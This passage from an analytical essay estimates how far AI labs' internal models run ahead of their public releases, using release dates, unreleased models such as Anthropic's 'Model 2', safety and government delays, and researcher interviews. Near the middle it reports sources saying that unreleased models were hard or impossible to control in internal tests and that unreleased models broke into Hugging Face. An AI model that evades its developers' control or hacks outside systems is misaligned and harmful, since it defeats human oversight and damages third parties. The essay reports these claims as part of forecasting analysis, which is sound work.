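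| Unit distance model | early May 2026 | 20 May 2026 | early September 2026, if Astra is at least as good | up to 4 months |

The AI 2027 forecast's distribution gives only about a one-in-five chance of a gap of 3.5 months or more. These models would be strong evidence that the distribution is too low if they had been picked at random, but people remember them because the models or their delays were remarkable. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) lists less remarkable models that labs also used internally before release, including Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the only duration it gives is six months, for GPT-4.

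### Mathematics and coding

Two of the four cases are about mathematics, while the AI 2027 forecast extrapolates performance on software and AI research tasks. A lab can be months ahead in one of these areas and barely ahead in the other.

Mathematical problems are precise and proofs can be checked, so progress is easier to train for and recognise. A lab can also use a lot of computing power on one famous problem and announce only its successes. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that labs often leave out how many attempts they made and what these cost. One correct proof in a thousand attempts is enough to solve a problem, but a model has to be far more reliable than that to do well on an 80% time horizon.

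Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that nobody systematically compares models on the same open problems, so it is unclear when AI first became capable of such proofs. An older public model might have disproved the unit distance conjecture if someone had given it enough attempts. If so, the gap for that capability would be shorter than the dates suggest, or zero.

Astra is a useful test case because outsiders measured it soon after its mathematical results. On 1 August, about a month before its release, OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Yet Willison (2026) reported that Astra only equalled the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and beat it by 2 points on the company's index of coding agents. Inferring a large coding lead from the August results would therefore have been a mistake,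 at least for the version that OpenAI released. The internal version may have had much more time to reason.

Still, a method that first proves useful in mathematics can also improve coding, perhaps after a delay. OpenAI described the unit distance model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics. According to The Decoder, Tworek said that the Olympiad result, OpenAI's agent and its entry in a programming contest all came from the same reinforcement learning system.

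### Two dates for one release

A model that goes to selected partners first has two possible "public" dates. For Mythos Preview, the gap is 1.4 months if measured to 7 April, when partners got access and everyone else got only scores, and 3.5 months if measured to 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. The difference between the two gaps is larger than the forecast's median adjustment.

A forecaster can start from either the announcement on 7 April or the general release on 9 June, as long as the gap subtracted is measured to the same date. Subtracting 1.4 months from the first or 3.5 months from the second gives the same day in February. But a forecaster who plots Mythos Preview at its April announcement and then subtracts the 3.5-month gap to general release would date the start of its internal use to late December, nine weeks before Anthropic's staff began using it.

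OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6, raised the same problem. The company opened it to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June and planned a general release within weeks (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). It published some benchmark results at once and kept the expanded set for the general release, so the date assigned to the model could depend on the benchmark used.

OpenAI also planned to split Astra's release, but by capability. It would release the model broadly while limiting its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A single release date would then be accurate for most uses but too early for hacking.

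### Reports of stronger models inside the labs

In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025), Acharya and Delaney argue that internal systems are often considerably ahead of public ones. They say that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend "months" inside the company before release while staff test and refine them, but they give no more precise estimate. "Months" suggests a gap longer than the forecast's median of 1.2 months, but it is also consistent with most of the forecast's 80% interval.

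Acharya and Delaney give a more definite reason why the gap could widen. Once a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, selling access to it helps competitors catch up. They note that Google already encouraged its engineers to use an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's own data. They expect that labs may never release some important systems.

Anthropic confirmed a year later that it had such a model. Its August 2026 risk report described "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5 and which staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. It also said the improvement was smaller than the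 one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

Even if a lab never releases a particular model, the internal-external gap closes when it releases another that is as capable, as Anthropic could do with a successor to Fable. It may be difficult to measure when this happens. Anthropic said that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured improvements between models, so Model 2 and a weaker public model could score nearly the same.

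Sources for Mills's November 2026 article said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had far more powerful unreleased models, which were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believed that the companies could release their strongest models safely. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

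Some of the public evidence in Mills's article is again mathematical, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hacking is much closer to software engineering than number theory is, so the break-in is better evidence that the lead extends to the skills in the forecast, though it still does not show how many months the lead was.

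OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. In the responses Mills reports, neither company disputes that the stronger models exist.

If a lab finishes a model and then delays its release, the gap grows. Delaying pre-training also postpones the internal model, so the gap can stay the same. If a lab stopped training altogether but kept releasing the models it had, the gap would shrink.

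### What could lengthen the gap

Shlegeris accepts that a lab with a clear lead would face less pressure to release its models. A superhuman coder could give one lab such a lead, so the gap could lengthen at the point where the forecast has to account for it.

Safety concerns have already delayed releases. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require this, so a forecaster relying on those rules would not have predicted the delay.

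In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September OpenAI was ready to announce a broad release. The delay seems to have lasted weeks rather than months.

Governments can impose delays too. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that the White House asked OpenAI to postpone the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, and that a similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned that restricting access would undercut the administration's strategy for staying ahead in AI. There is political pressure both for and against such delays, and the 2026 episodes are too few to show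 which will win.

Acharya and Delaney suggest using the delay as an "adaptation buffer" in which security firms use a new model to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can get it. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview. If policymakers came to see this buffer as a standard precaution, the gap could stay long even when a lab wanted to sell its model.

### The same number of months can mean more capability

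Faster research would make the internal-external gap matter more even if its length stayed the same, because each month of lead would contain more doublings.

Suppose the gap stays at two months while the doubling time for task length falls from four months to one. At the slower pace, the internal model is half a doubling ahead of the public one, so if the public model can do 10-hour tasks, the internal one can do tasks of about 14 hours. At the faster pace, the internal model is two doublings ahead and can do 40-hour tasks.

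| Internal-external gap | Internal time horizon relative to public, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 months | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |

Outsiders would also notice the acceleration late. If research sped up overnight, public releases would stay on the old trend of doubling every four months for another two months, because those models would have been developed before the change. By the time the public trend began to steepen, the lab would be two doublings ahead.

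To keep its internal model only 1.4 times ahead at the faster pace, the lab would have to cut the gap from two months to about two weeks. That may be hard. AI can speed up some safety testing, but faster research doesn't necessarily shorten government reviews or trials with outside partners.

None of this justifies subtracting more months from a forecast. With a two-month gap, the superhuman coder exists inside the lab two months before its release, whether the doubling time is four months or one. But with a shorter doubling time, the lab can do more in those two months, and the public models are a more misleading guide to its abilities. Shlegeris makes a related point about private information, that being two months behind could make much of an outside researcher's work irrelevant once progress is fast enough.

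A lead in time horizon can also be converted into months of progress. A fourfold lead equals eight months at the slower pace but only two at the faster one.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 10 expected labs to keep such models internal, 4 expected public release, and 6 gave answers in between.

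The most common reason researchers gave for expecting secrecy, in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Researchers in ten interviews mentioned limited computing power, since a lab can't use the same chips to serve customers and run its own research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, which would make selling that computing to the public a poor use of it. Researchers in six interviews mentioned security, including the risk that rivals would distill the model.

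One PhD student expected labs to keep their largest models private and sell cheaper ones distilled from them. This would make the gap hard to see, because labs would still be releasing new models while holding back their best.

Field and colleagues also report that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research capabilities for internal use. This share is probably larger because the question was broader. Someone can expect more restrictions without expecting labs to withhold these models altogether.

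The results are at best suggestive as a forecast. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through referrals and professional contacts. Claude sorted the interviews into categories. More importantly for the size of the adjustment, the categories do not include how long a model would stay internal, so someone who expected a three-month delay and someone who expected permanent secrecy could both count as expecting internal deployment.

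Interviewees also described pressures against secrecy, most often the need for money, which came up in ten interviews. A startup founder thought researchers overrate the chance of secrecy because labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. In four interviews, researchers argued that outside customers would find valuable uses that a lab lacks the expertise to find. Others mentioned company culture, including Meta's tradition of openness. A few doubted that a lab could keep its advantage even if it tried, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries independently.

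The possibility that governments would stop labs from keeping such models to themselves came up in seven interviews. One researcher at a frontier lab predicted that the FBI would raid labs that did this. So far, the US government's best-known interventions have instead delayed public access and left the models inside the labs. Even if officials demanded access to an internal model, the public would not necessarily get it sooner.
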